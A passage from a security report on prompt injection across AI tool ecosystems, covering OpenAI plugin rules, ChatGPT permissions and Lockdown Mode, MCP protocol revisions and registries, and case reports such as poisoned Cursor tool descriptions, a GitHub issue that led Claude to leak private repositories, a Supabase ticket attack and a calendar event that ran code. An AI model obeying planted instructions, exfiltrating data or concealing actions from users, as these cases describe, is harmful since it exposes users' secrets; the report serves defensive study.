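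Scanning definitions does not check the code that runs on the developer's server. OpenAI keeps the definition but no copy of the code, and developers can change the code or the live results without a scan as long as they stay within the published definition. For example, the notes plugin's publisher could edit the server code so that each search also sends the user's query to another company. Because the description would stay the same, the next daily scan would find nothing new. The publisher could also add an instruction to the search results to look up the user's bank correspondence. That instruction would enter the model's context just as a poisoned description would.

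This gap existed under the old rule too. A reply in the second forum thread explained that OpenAI took a snapshot of the tool list at submission but sent the actual calls to the live server. OpenAI also does not restrict where the server may send data afterwards, leaving that to the developer's hosting environment. According to its June 2026 whitepaper, OpenAI does monitor custom MCP servers for malicious content while they are in use, so it may still catch a hostile result.

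Code in a plugin's visible interface is more restricted. It runs in a sandbox and can contact only the domains the developer has declared. But a page embedded in that interface follows its own network rules. In April OpenAI strongly encouraged developers to avoid embedded pages. It now accepts them from the server's own domain if the developer justifies them in writing, though the review may take longer.

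### Rules about other plugins

Several of OpenAI's publishing rules concern what one plugin may do to another. The oldest is the fair-play rule, which was already in the April 2026 guidelines. It bans developers from using any text the model can read, including names and annotations, to manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins. An instruction in a description to prefer one shop's plugin over its competitors breaks this rule. The adding tool in Invariant Labs' experiment would also break it, because its description contained false guidance about a different server's mail tool.

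OpenAI added further rules after April. Each tool must now work independently. A developer may not tell the model to call another plugin to finish the job, and must build any such dependency into the plugin itself. This makes review easier, because a description that sends the model to someone else's mail tool is a violation regardless of its purpose.

OpenAI also added a ban on generic executors that enable operations the developer has not individually exposed for review. Without the ban, a developer could expose a single tool called "run", have the model fetch a list of operations from the server, and let "run" carry out whichever one the model picks. The scan would show one tool, while the server could offer a hundred operations and add more at any time. Holding back changed descriptions would then achieve little.

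The guidelines also now prohibit plugin text that seeks secrets, directs unauthorised transfers of data, overrides safeguards or conceals behaviour, even if the instructions are encoded. The list closely matches the techniques researchers had demonstrated with poisoned descriptions. OpenAI does not cite any finding as the reason for the list, so the only link between the two is that the research came first.

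These rules govern what developers may publish. They don't prevent the model from calling two compliant plugins in a row, and OpenAI's own example of data retrieval followed by a ticket requires this. Only a safeguard that acts while ChatGPT is running can interrupt an attack like the one from the hotel page.

One such barrier is the parameter constraint, which lets Enterprise administrators limit the values that the model can put into a tool's inputs. For instance, an administrator can allow the mail tool to send only to the company's own domain. In the hotel example, the message to the attacker's address would then fail at step 8 even if the model followed the page's instructions. OpenAI also suggests restricting mail searches to approved senders, which would keep many strangers' messages out of the model's context. ChatGPT can read the constraint beforehand and help the user rephrase a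 request that would break it.

OpenAI says its defences against data theft follow a "source-and-sink" model. Roughly, a source is somewhere hostile text can get in, and a sink is an action through which data can get out. In the whitepaper, OpenAI names AgentFlayer, a publicised attack chain that used planted prompts, and says its monitors and tools can mitigate such prompts. It does not say there that AgentFlayer led to any particular safeguard.

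### When ChatGPT asks permission

ChatGPT now has four permission levels for apps, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out. Applied to the hotel attack, they work as follows:

| Setting | Searching the mailbox | Sending the message |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs without asking | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if ChatGPT treats it as low-risk | ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
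| Allow all actions | Runs without asking | Runs without asking if supported |

Under the third setting, which applies unless another policy overrides it, ChatGPT assesses the risk of an action instead of simply separating reading from writing. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, changing who has access to a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information. This improves on the defaults for custom GPTs, which depended heavily on the type of web request. It also makes the outcome harder for users to predict, because they cannot look up in advance how ChatGPT will classify every action.

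"Allow all" carries an elevated risk, and OpenAI leaves it out of the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus. It may still be available for an individual app or connected account. Even when it is selected, ChatGPT can refuse an action for safety reasons.

ChatGPT still has an "always allow" button, but now only for eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. Members of managed workspaces do not get it as a lasting permission, and it does not appear for actions that need additional safety review. The new button may cover more actions than the old one, however. The old button covered a single operation, whereas OpenAI describes the new one as allowing "supported future actions" without repeated prompts.

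OpenAI's promises about when ChatGPT asks for confirmation have varied. In its June whitepaper, OpenAI told business customers that ChatGPT requires confirmation before any external write action, but also described a workspace setting under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions. According to the current help page for custom servers, ChatGPT "may ask" before a write, depending on permissions and context. Administrators who want every write confirmed therefore need a setting that requires it. Even then, users may not read the prompts carefully enough for them to work.

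ChatGPT and Codex share a plugin directory, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's controls on custom MCP connections do not directly govern Codex's command-line tool or its code editor extensions. Companies have to configure those tools separately.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels on 13 February 2026 in response to the general threat of prompt injection, rather than any single report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), Lockdown Mode was for a small number of people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams. It was initially available in ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves.

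Lockdown Mode limits the ways data can leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can read only cached web pages, so its browser sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It cannot show images in ordinary answers, which blocks the method Rehberger used with his tic-tac-toe GPT. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable, ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and users cannot let code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, connect to the network. Uploads, memory and image generation still work.

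OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that a cached page or an uploaded file may still contain a prompt injection that affects the answer. The mode is designed to stop the last stage of the theft, when the data is sent out. Willison (2026) approved of this choice because blocking that stage is the easiest way to break the lethal trifecta without making the assistant far less useful. He also valued that the limits are deterministic, meaning that fixed software rules apply them without an AI model judging each case. But he pointed out that the existence of such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

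How far Lockdown Mode covers apps depends on the account. For personal accounts, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that the mode allowed connectors that use synced data, which OpenAI has already copied into an index, but blocked live access and write actions. OpenAI now words this more loosely, saying the mode blocks live access and writes "when those actions conflict with its security protections". In the hotel example, Lockdown Mode should protect a personal user from the final email, though the newer wording allows exceptions.

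In managed workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable every app, because some work depends on them. Administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, and against allowing write actions in trusted apps unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. It considers read actions in trusted apps less likely to leak data, but notes that they can still retrieve the data an attacker wants. If an administrator allows unrestricted email sending, the hotel attack could still succeed.

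Other gaps in Lockdown Mode are deliberate. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported in June that users could not combine it with Developer Mode, the setting for testing custom tools. OpenAI's help page then described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk". OpenAI has since removed that statement, and the page now calls prompt injection a known security risk.

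OpenAI puts Elevated Risk labels on some features in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, without disabling them. The main example is network access in Codex. OpenAI says its standard warranties do not cover the labelled features, so the label also shifts some of the risk to the customer. The company plans to remove a label once it judges that safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use.

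### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI is closing custom GPTs in stages. By 18 August 2026, its help pages said that personal accounts could not create new ones, according to a user's forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Creation ended in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October. Pickaxe, a competitor, reports that this was a month later than first planned. The standard retirement date for custom GPTs in those workspaces is 11 December 2026. Workspaces with an approved deferral or under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027.

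OpenAI's stated reasons concern the product, as they did with the first plugins. It wants creators to move from GPTs to plugins because plugins combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. The migration turns a GPT's instructions into a skill and keeps its connected apps, but Pickaxe reports that builders have to recreate custom actions separately.

The move also removes the rule that a GPT could use apps or actions but not both. A public plugin can connect only one MCP server, which limits what a single publisher can combine in one package, but a workspace plugin can include several apps. OpenAI's example gathers updates from Slack and the project tracker Linear. The separation between custom GPTs and saved memory also ends, because plugins run in ordinary ChatGPT, where OpenAI says memory can help decide whether to call an app and what to put in the request. An app receives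 only what that request contains, but the request can now include personal details from earlier conversations.

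## The Model Context Protocol, its registry and the curated directories

OpenAI's plugins, Claude's connectors and most coding agents connect to outside services through MCP, so one change to the protocol can affect several marketplaces. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and maintainers from several companies now develop it.

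The maintainers publish the specification in dated revisions, which contain both binding requirements and recommendations. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) argues that MCP leaves many constraints optional to suit different agents, and that the resulting programming libraries are easy to misuse. Attackers can exploit these gaps to inject prompts silently or take a service down.

### From local programs to accounts, 2024 and 2025

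The protocol's first revision, of November 2024, suited a single AI application (the host) talking to programs on the same computer (local servers). The host starts each local server and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, a method known as stdio. Jaiswal (2026) recalls in *MCP 2026-07-28* that many early servers ran this way with no authorisation.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, so that a remote server with thousands of users can check whose data, such as a mailbox, it is opening. The revision also added tool annotations. The protocol's changelog cites no security finding for either change. Authorisation is still optional, and local servers take any credentials they need from the computer they run on.

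The June 2025 revision has a clearer origin. It required hosts to use resource indicators, which identify the server that an access token is meant for. An access token is the string a host sends with each request to prove that the user granted access. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog states that the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens. *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, a post on den.dev, the personal site of Den Delimarsky, now one of MCP's lead maintainers, traces the requirement to an issue in the MCP repository that described a potential phishing problem rather than a known theft.

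### What binding a token to one server prevents

Delimarsky's example starts with a user who searches for a travel server and finds a blog post recommending one. The address in the post looks right, but it has a capital I where the real one has a lower-case l. Without resource indicators, the attack works like this:

1. The user connects the host to the fake server, which has copied the real server's sign-in details and so directs the host to the real sign-in service.
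2. The user signs in on a page that is entirely legitimate. The service issues a token, and the host hands it to the fake server.
3. The fake server presents the token to the real one and reads the user's data.

With resource indicators, when the host requests a token, it includes the address of the server it is actually connected to. The fake server cannot change that value, because the host derives it from the address the user entered. The sign-in service can show the user the odd address, refuse the request, or issue a token marked only for the fake server. If the fake server then presents that token at step 3, the real server rejects it because it is marked for a different server.

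The host cannot make this work by itself. Delimarsky called the measure "best-effort" because a sign-in service that does not support the standard ignores the address and issues an ordinary token. The real server also has to check the mark, as the current Model Context Protocol authorisation rules require. The rules also bar servers from accepting or passing along tokens meant for anyone else.

None of this affects the hotel attack, in which the planted text changes only the requests the model sends. The sign-in service marked the token for the mail server, so the server correctly accepts it.

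Authorisation can still limit the damage by granting fewer permissions. The November 2025 revision let servers request extra permissions when a task needs them, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog. A mail server could start with permission to read and request permission to send when the user first wants to send an email. In the hotel example, the user would see an unexpected consent page before any message went out. But hosts are supposed to keep earlier permissions when they request new ones, so the page would not appear if the user had already sent an email through the assistant.

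The June 2025 revision also added a page of security guidance, *Security Best Practices*, which uses the term "confused deputy" for an attack that involves no language model. Some MCP servers connect hosts to another company's service and use one fixed identity there for every host. Once a user approves that identity, the company's sign-in service may remember the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new host with their own return address and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the sign-in service recognises the cookie, skips the consent page and sends the sign-in code to the attacker.

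The guidance requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each host. This fully solves the problem if developers do it, because ordinary software can check which host made a request.

### Annotations as hints

The March 2025 annotations are four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with an "open world" of outside parties. By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and interact with outside parties. But many servers ship without annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

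Reviewers noticed the trust problem while annotations were still a proposal. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use an annotation it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. Under the current specification, hosts are still supposed to distrust annotations from unknown servers.

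The rule matters because a false label can be worse than none. A cautious host asks the user before running an unlabelled tool that deletes files, but if the server labels that tool read-only and the host accepts the label, the host runs it without asking. The specification lets each host decide which servers to trust, though, and most hosts trust any server the user has installed, so they also accept the labels of a malicious server once it is installed.

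Even accurate labels have limits, since a read-only mailbox search can still return a stranger's instructions. The open-world hint is the most useful one here because the host can use it to identify tools that may return untrusted content. The blog post suggests that a host could treat a session as tainted after it calls an open-world tool, or block such tools once the session has accessed private data. When the post appeared in March 2026, no host let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

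Five proposals for new or related labels were open at that point, and the July revision adopted none of them. The Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations is still considering whether to label tool results as well as tool definitions. That would help especially with email, since one search can return both a colleague's message and an attacker's, and a fixed label on the search tool would be the same for both.

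### The July 2026 revision

The largest revision of the protocol so far came out on 28 July 2026, and the maintainers made it mainly to help servers scale. Until then, a host opened a session with a server and had to send later requests to the machine that held the session, unless the operator ran a shared session store. Requests are now stateless. Each one carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities, so any of the operator's machines can answer it. A server that needs to remember something gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary input.

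The redesign's one direct benefit for users is that a server may now ask them for input only while it is handling a request from the host. Earlier revisions only recommended this restriction. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the maintainers promise that "a user is never prompted out of nowhere". A malicious server can still ask for a password during a call the model has made, but not when it has no request to handle.

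The main change to authorisation is a defence against mix-up attacks, in which a host that uses many sign-in services can confuse one with another. A malicious service may exploit this confusion to obtain a one-time sign-in code that an honest service sent to the host. Under the new rules, sign-in services should include their identity in the reply. If they do, the host must check that it matches the identity it recorded earlier before using the code. Hosts must also not use their credentials for one sign-in service with any other.

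The maintainers explained that this kind of attack is more common in MCP because one host connects to many servers. They named a class of attack, but no researcher or incident. Researchers had by then disclosed several attacks on MCP hosts, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog mentions none of them.

A month before the release, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that the revision would make OAuth 2.1 mandatory. The published rules are weaker, because servers don't have to offer authorisation, though those that offer it over the web should follow the framework.

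The maintainers also deprecated three features:

- Roots, through which a host told a server which folders to work in.
- Sampling, through which a server asked the host's model to write text for it.
- Logging, through which a server sent log messages to the host.

Sampling matters most for cross-tool attacks because it reversed the usual direction of requests. Jaiswal writes that it "complicated trust boundaries" and made servers harder to reason about. A server could ask the host to include context from all the other connected servers. In the November 2025 revision, the maintainers began to discourage this option, but they also extended Sampling by letting servers supply tools for the model to use. All three features will keep working for at least a year, so hosts that support Sampling still have to defend against its misuse.

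The release also includes MCP Apps, an extension for interactive interfaces that a server displays inside the conversation. Tools must declare the templates for these interfaces in advance, so a host can inspect them before anything runs. This declaration does not include the data that later fills the templates. A click inside the interface goes through the same consent checks as a direct tool call.

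Tool descriptions got no such protection. A host can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, and servers now state how long a host may reuse its stored copy, but neither measure pins a description to the version the user approved. The changelog lists no requirement that a host compare a new description with the approved one, so a server can still swap in a poisoned description unless the host or the marketplace prevents it.

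### The case that developers inherited the work

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, is most worried about handles. Session numbers used to travel in a part of the request that the model never saw, but handles appear in the conversation, so an attacker can plant text instructing the model to reveal a handle or use a different one. Backslash Security adds that handles have "zero built-in binding" to a user and that each developer will check them differently.

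The maintainers' security guidance now has a section on this attack, though it does not mention the critics. Servers must not treat a handle as proof of identity. They should make handles hard to guess, store each one under its owner's verified identity, and reject it from anyone else. A server that does this will reject both a stolen handle used from a different account and a handle that an attacker plants in the user's conversation.

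The reply is sound but doesn't fully answer the objection, because storing handles by owner is only a recommendation and developers have to build it themselves. Storing them this way also can't help if planted text makes the model choose the wrong one of the user's own handles, since every identity check would pass. However, Kale and Backslash Security may make the old design look safer than it was, because the guidance for earlier revisions had a section on session hijacking.

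The network company Akamai (2026) examined the release candidate and found several similar shifts, which SC Media summarised. The maintainers had already dealt with some of them.

| Change | Risk | Requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Headers repeat the name of the tool | A security gateway approves the header while the server runs something else | Servers must reject requests whose header and body disagree |
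| Each request describes the host | An attacker adds false details to gain privileges | Akamai advises treating all such details as untrusted |
| Servers can show interactive pages | A hostile script runs inside the AI application | Hosts confine the page to a sandbox and can review its template |
| Servers can run long tasks | A caller starts costly work and disconnects | Akamai advises quotas |

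Maxim Zavodchik of Akamai told SecurityWeek that the update removed older risks from the protocol itself, but that critical boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them. The US National Security Agency had published guidance in May, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which Kale cites as a warning that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) confirm in *The New MCP Roadmap* that most of the security work in the July cycle went into authorisation. Their next priority is a standard way for servers to recognise agents that act while the user is absent. They also plan to finish a method for token holders to prove that a token is theirs, which would make stolen tokens much less useful. These plans cover how servers identify callers but do not address prompt injection. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and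 Soria Parra, 2026) lists the next revision as due on 30 March 2027.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command on the user's computer. The command usually comes from a configuration file, and whoever controls that configuration can run anything the host is allowed to run. In January 2026, OX Security told Anthropic that this was a flaw in MCP's design. Many applications were letting outside input reach the command, and the official libraries did not prevent it.

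OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. Their work led to at least ten vulnerability listings of high or critical severity, all of which OX Security attributes to this one cause. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 7,374 as the number of public servers OX Security confirmed as vulnerable, whereas the 200,000 in OX Security's title is an estimate. The 150 million downloads indicate how widely developers use the affected software, but not how many applications let a stranger influence the command.

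Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It replied that running a command is an explicit part of how local servers work, that the design is "a secure default", and that developers are responsible for cleaning any input they pass to it. Two makers of software built on MCP agreed. LangChain said application authors must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP said the protocol starts a program by design, which it did not consider a vulnerability.

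Both positions have merit. A host cannot start a local program without running a command, so no revision could remove that ability altogether. But OX Security argues that the official libraries should do the checking. If they refused unexpected commands, every application built on them would benefit, whereas now each developer has to notice the danger separately. The ten or more listings suggest that many do not. However, legitimate servers start in many different ways, so a stricter library would stop some of them from working.

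The maintainers had already addressed one version of the problem. In July 2025, Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that attackers could distribute malicious configurations through links that install a server with one click. His proposal described this threat but did not cite a particular report. Techzine lists the resulting requirements among the security improvements in the November 2025 revision. A host that offers one-click installation must now show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and wait for approval. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox.

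This protects someone using their own computer, if they can judge whether the command is safe. It does much less for a website that lets visitors supply a configuration and then runs the command on its own machines, because the visitor who approves the command may be the attacker. The maintainers currently plan to have local servers use the same message format as remote ones, but that would not settle the argument because it would not change how a host starts local servers.

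### The official registry

The maintainers launched a preview of the MCP Registry in September 2025. It holds publishers' descriptions of their own servers but no code. The Model Context Protocol (2025) launch post describes it as a starting point for other marketplaces to build their own selections. Hosts are not meant to read from it directly.

The registry's main safeguard is a check on names. According to the Model Context Protocol instructions, a publisher who signs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only under names that begin with io.github.alice. A company can instead use its web domain after proving that it controls the domain. Like OpenAI's domain check, this doesn't establish whether the publisher is honest.

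The registry's ownership check has itself had a security flaw, CVE-2026-45781. Such a flaw is more serious here than it would be in a reviewed directory, because the registry offers little other assurance. If an attacker could publish under a name they did not own, marketplaces that copy the registry's entries could spread the false entry.

Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They keep servers that are buggy or have known security vulnerabilities, and they tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave its details available, and each downstream marketplace decides whether to drop the server.

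The registry team leaves code scanning to downstream marketplaces and to the package registries where publishers keep their code, such as npm for JavaScript. Antanavicius, who works on the registry, told Socket that the team was deferring source-code scanning and "tool poisoning countermeasures", which include checks for poisoned tool descriptions, until after the first version.

This division of labour leaves gaps. Package registries look for malicious code, so they can miss a poisoned description, which is plain text that does nothing until a model reads it. A remote server may have no public package to scan. In both cases, any remaining check has to come from the downstream marketplace.

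### Four curated directories

Docker, Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic each run a directory of servers they have selected, and they differ most in how much control they keep after listing a server. Docker keeps the most control over local servers. Its catalogue, which opened in 2025, distributes them as containers, which are packages that run isolated from the rest of the computer. Docker builds many of these containers itself from a fixed version of the source code and signs them, so the publisher can't change Docker's copy by editing the original. Publishers may also supply containers they built themselves, which are isolated in the same way but lack Docker's assurance about where the code came from.

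Microsoft announced comparable rules for Windows in May 2025. To appear in the Windows registry, a server would need signed code, a verifiable package identity, a declaration of the privileges it wanted and a security test of its interfaces. Its tool definitions could not change while it ran. Microsoft named tool poisoning and prompt injection among the threats behind the design, but did not attribute the rules to a specific report.

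GitHub's directory, launched in September 2025, relies more on openness, linking each entry to a repository where users can see who maintains the server and read its code. Under its policy, the official registry relies on GitHub to moderate more closely than it does itself. But GitHub does not run the server, so isolation depends on the editor or agent that installs it. Pinning a server to one version helps only if that program uses the pinned version, and some coding agents have not.

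Anthropic's directory for Claude lists many remote servers, whose code Anthropic cannot pin to a fixed version. Its 2025 policy required publishers to control the services their servers connect to and to annotate their tools. It also barred servers from steering Claude towards other servers' tools or interfering with them, much as OpenAI's fair-play rule does.

Containers and signatures offer little protection against the hotel attack. A container can keep a mail server away from the user's files, but the server still needs access to the mailbox and the internet.

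## Case reports of cross-tool attacks since 2025

Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated attacks like the hotel example against widely used hosts and MCP servers. In most cases, the tools were not malicious and worked as their publishers intended. The researchers generally attacked accounts and data they had set up themselves, and none of the main disclosures identifies a victim. Vendors' responses varied widely, partly because it was often hard to tell which product was at fault.

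### Poisoned descriptions in Cursor

In an experiment that Invariant Labs published in April 2025, a poisoned tool description from one server led Cursor to misuse another server's mail tool. Cursor's messages to the user never mentioned the attacker's address, which appeared only in the inputs to the tool call.

In another experiment, Invariant Labs used a poisoned addition tool to exploit Cursor's ability to read files. The researchers wrote in the tool's description that the model had to read two files before adding any numbers and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. One file held an SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The other was Cursor's list of MCP servers, where users often keep credentials for other services. Cursor's confirmation request did not show the files' contents, and the researchers also included an instruction for the model to distract the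 user by explaining the arithmetic.

Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor as susceptible but reported no reply from any of them. It asked hosts to show users the full tool descriptions and to control how data moves between servers, and recommended its own software for the second task.

### A GitHub issue that exposes private repositories

A month later, Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that an attacker did not need a malicious tool. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using a test account with one public repository (a store of a project's code and files) and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers planted their instructions in one.

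The user only asked Claude to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the private repositories, and then opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public project. Anyone could see the pull request, which contained the names of private projects, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Although one server supplied every tool, this was a cross-tool attack, because text from the tool for reading issues caused Claude to misuse the tools for reading files and opening pull requests.

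Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs argued that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls. Its demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and the researchers also took this as evidence that safety training was not enough to prevent such attacks.

Invariant Labs said the GitHub MCP server's code was not at fault, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstrated attack did not exploit a bug in it. The server could read private data because it worked through the user's account.

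flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* disputed that this was a vulnerability, calling it a configuration problem that users could solve by choosing different options when they created their GitHub access token. That is true of the demonstration, since a token limited to the public repository would have left nothing private to steal. But a developer who wants help with both public and private code would have to keep two tokens and switch between them. Invariant Labs proposed using software to enforce a similar separation by limiting an agent to one repository per session.

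GitHub made several changes over the following months. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories, and gave prompt injection as a reason. This check would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary and a moving plan don't look like credentials.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced two measures aimed at the hostile text itself. The first, which is on by default, removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. It does not block visible instructions. The second is lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). If someone without this access wrote an issue, the tool for reading it returns an error.

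Lockdown mode should have kept the planted issue out of Claude's context, but it also keeps out honest bug reports from strangers. GitHub gives issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, as an example of a workflow an attacker might hijack, and many public projects get most of those reports from outsiders. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had called an early proposal for such a filter, made on the server's repository, "interesting but crude" for this reason. GitHub did not name Invariant Labs when it introduced the mode, so the only evidence linking the mode to Invariant's findings is the order of events and the early proposal.

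The GitHub MCP server's lockdown mode was still optional when Classmethod tested it in August 2026 for *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). An earlier flaw affected people who shared one copy of the server over the web. The server ran the mode's access checks for all of them with the first user's credentials, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026). The flaw's entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, is *GO-2026-5779* (2026), dated 7 July.

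The December release also lets users load individual tools by name, which may be just as useful for security, though GitHub promoted it mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. Someone who only wants issues summarised can leave out the tools that write to GitHub, which removes the route the private data took in the demonstration.

### A support ticket in a Supabase database

Supabase provides databases for application developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack by researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions written by a customer. Cursor follows these instructions, reading a private table of access tokens and adding its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can see them.

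Supabase normally uses row-level security to restrict each user to certain rows of a table, but in this set-up the server used a privileged account exempt from those restrictions. As in the GitHub case, a single server provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Supabase disputed parts of this account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025). The company said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It said row-level security remained in force, but acknowledged that an MCP server might run with higher privileges, as this one had. It also attributed the problem to how models use tools in general rather than to MCP.

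But Supabase accepted the main point and was unusually open about its defences. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also tried using models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, so Supabase advised developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a running application. The post's author had first wanted to argue about General Analysis's set-up, but conceded that many people who build software alone with AI do work directly on their live databases.

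Supabase also has a read-only mode, which it introduced because people feared that a model would delete or change their data. Willison pointed out that the mode would also stop the agent from writing stolen tokens into the ticket. The mode would not prevent the theft if the host had also loaded a web or mail tool, since the agent could still read the tokens and send them out through that tool. In July 2026, Supabase recommended read-only mode "by default", but developers still had to add it to the server's address.

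The advice has since become less strict. In May 2026, Supabase still told developers in its documentation never to connect the server to production data. By October, Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a version of that documentation hosted by Snap for its own cloud, allowed a connection when the task required production data, if the developer limited the connection to one project, made it read-only and restricted the available tools. The newer text discusses agents that monitor systems unattended, which may explain the change, because an agent needs access to a live system to monitor it.

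The newer version also describes a confirmation for destructive database commands. The ticket attack would probably not trigger it, because the attack reads one table and adds a row to another without deleting anything.

### A calendar event that runs code

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude's desktop extensions. These are MCP servers that users install from Anthropic's marketplace with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges on the computer.

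LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack on Claude when it was connected to Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. The researchers created a calendar event whose text asked for code to be downloaded and run. The user then told Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". A human assistant would have taken this as a request to sort out the schedule, but Claude downloaded and ran the code. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared.

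LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and said it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. Those counts measure how widely people used the extensions, but not how many had installed a pair as dangerous as this one and allowed it to run without asking.

Anthropic declined to change the design and told LayerX that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because users choose which local servers to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the victim would need to have "granted permission to run them without prompts", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. This would explain why LayerX saw no confirmation.

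This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who installs a program for running commands and turns off its prompts has taken a serious risk, and Anthropic can't make every such program safe. But LayerX's complaint was that calendar text could pass to the command runner without the user's informed consent, which it said should be required at least once. Users approve each tool separately and are not asked about using the two together. A developer who lets Desktop Commander run freely while writing code has probably not thought about extending that permission to anyone who can put an event in their calendar.

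Anthropic had responded differently to an earlier report from Koi Security, which found prompt injection flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic's bug bounty programme verified the flaws as high severity. One likely reason is that Koi had found faults in particular extensions that Anthropic published, whereas LayerX's attack depended on how Claude combined two extensions.

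### Mail and other accounts connected to ChatGPT

Researchers have repeatedly used email to attack ChatGPT. In a case described by BeyondMachines, the user asked ChatGPT's deep research agent to analyse their email, and a planted message led it to send personal data to the attacker. The data left through OpenAI's own infrastructure, without a confirmation or any visible sign, so an employer monitoring the user's computer for suspicious traffic would have found little.

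Radware's *ZombieAgent* added a way for such an attack to spread. ChatGPT extracts email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sends the same malicious message to each of them. Radware demonstrated the attack mainly with Gmail, but argued that any connected service, such as Slack or Google Drive, could both expose private data and let in hostile text. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported another case from the security company Check Point, in which a planted instruction made ChatGPT read a connected Gmail account and relay the contents to another account.

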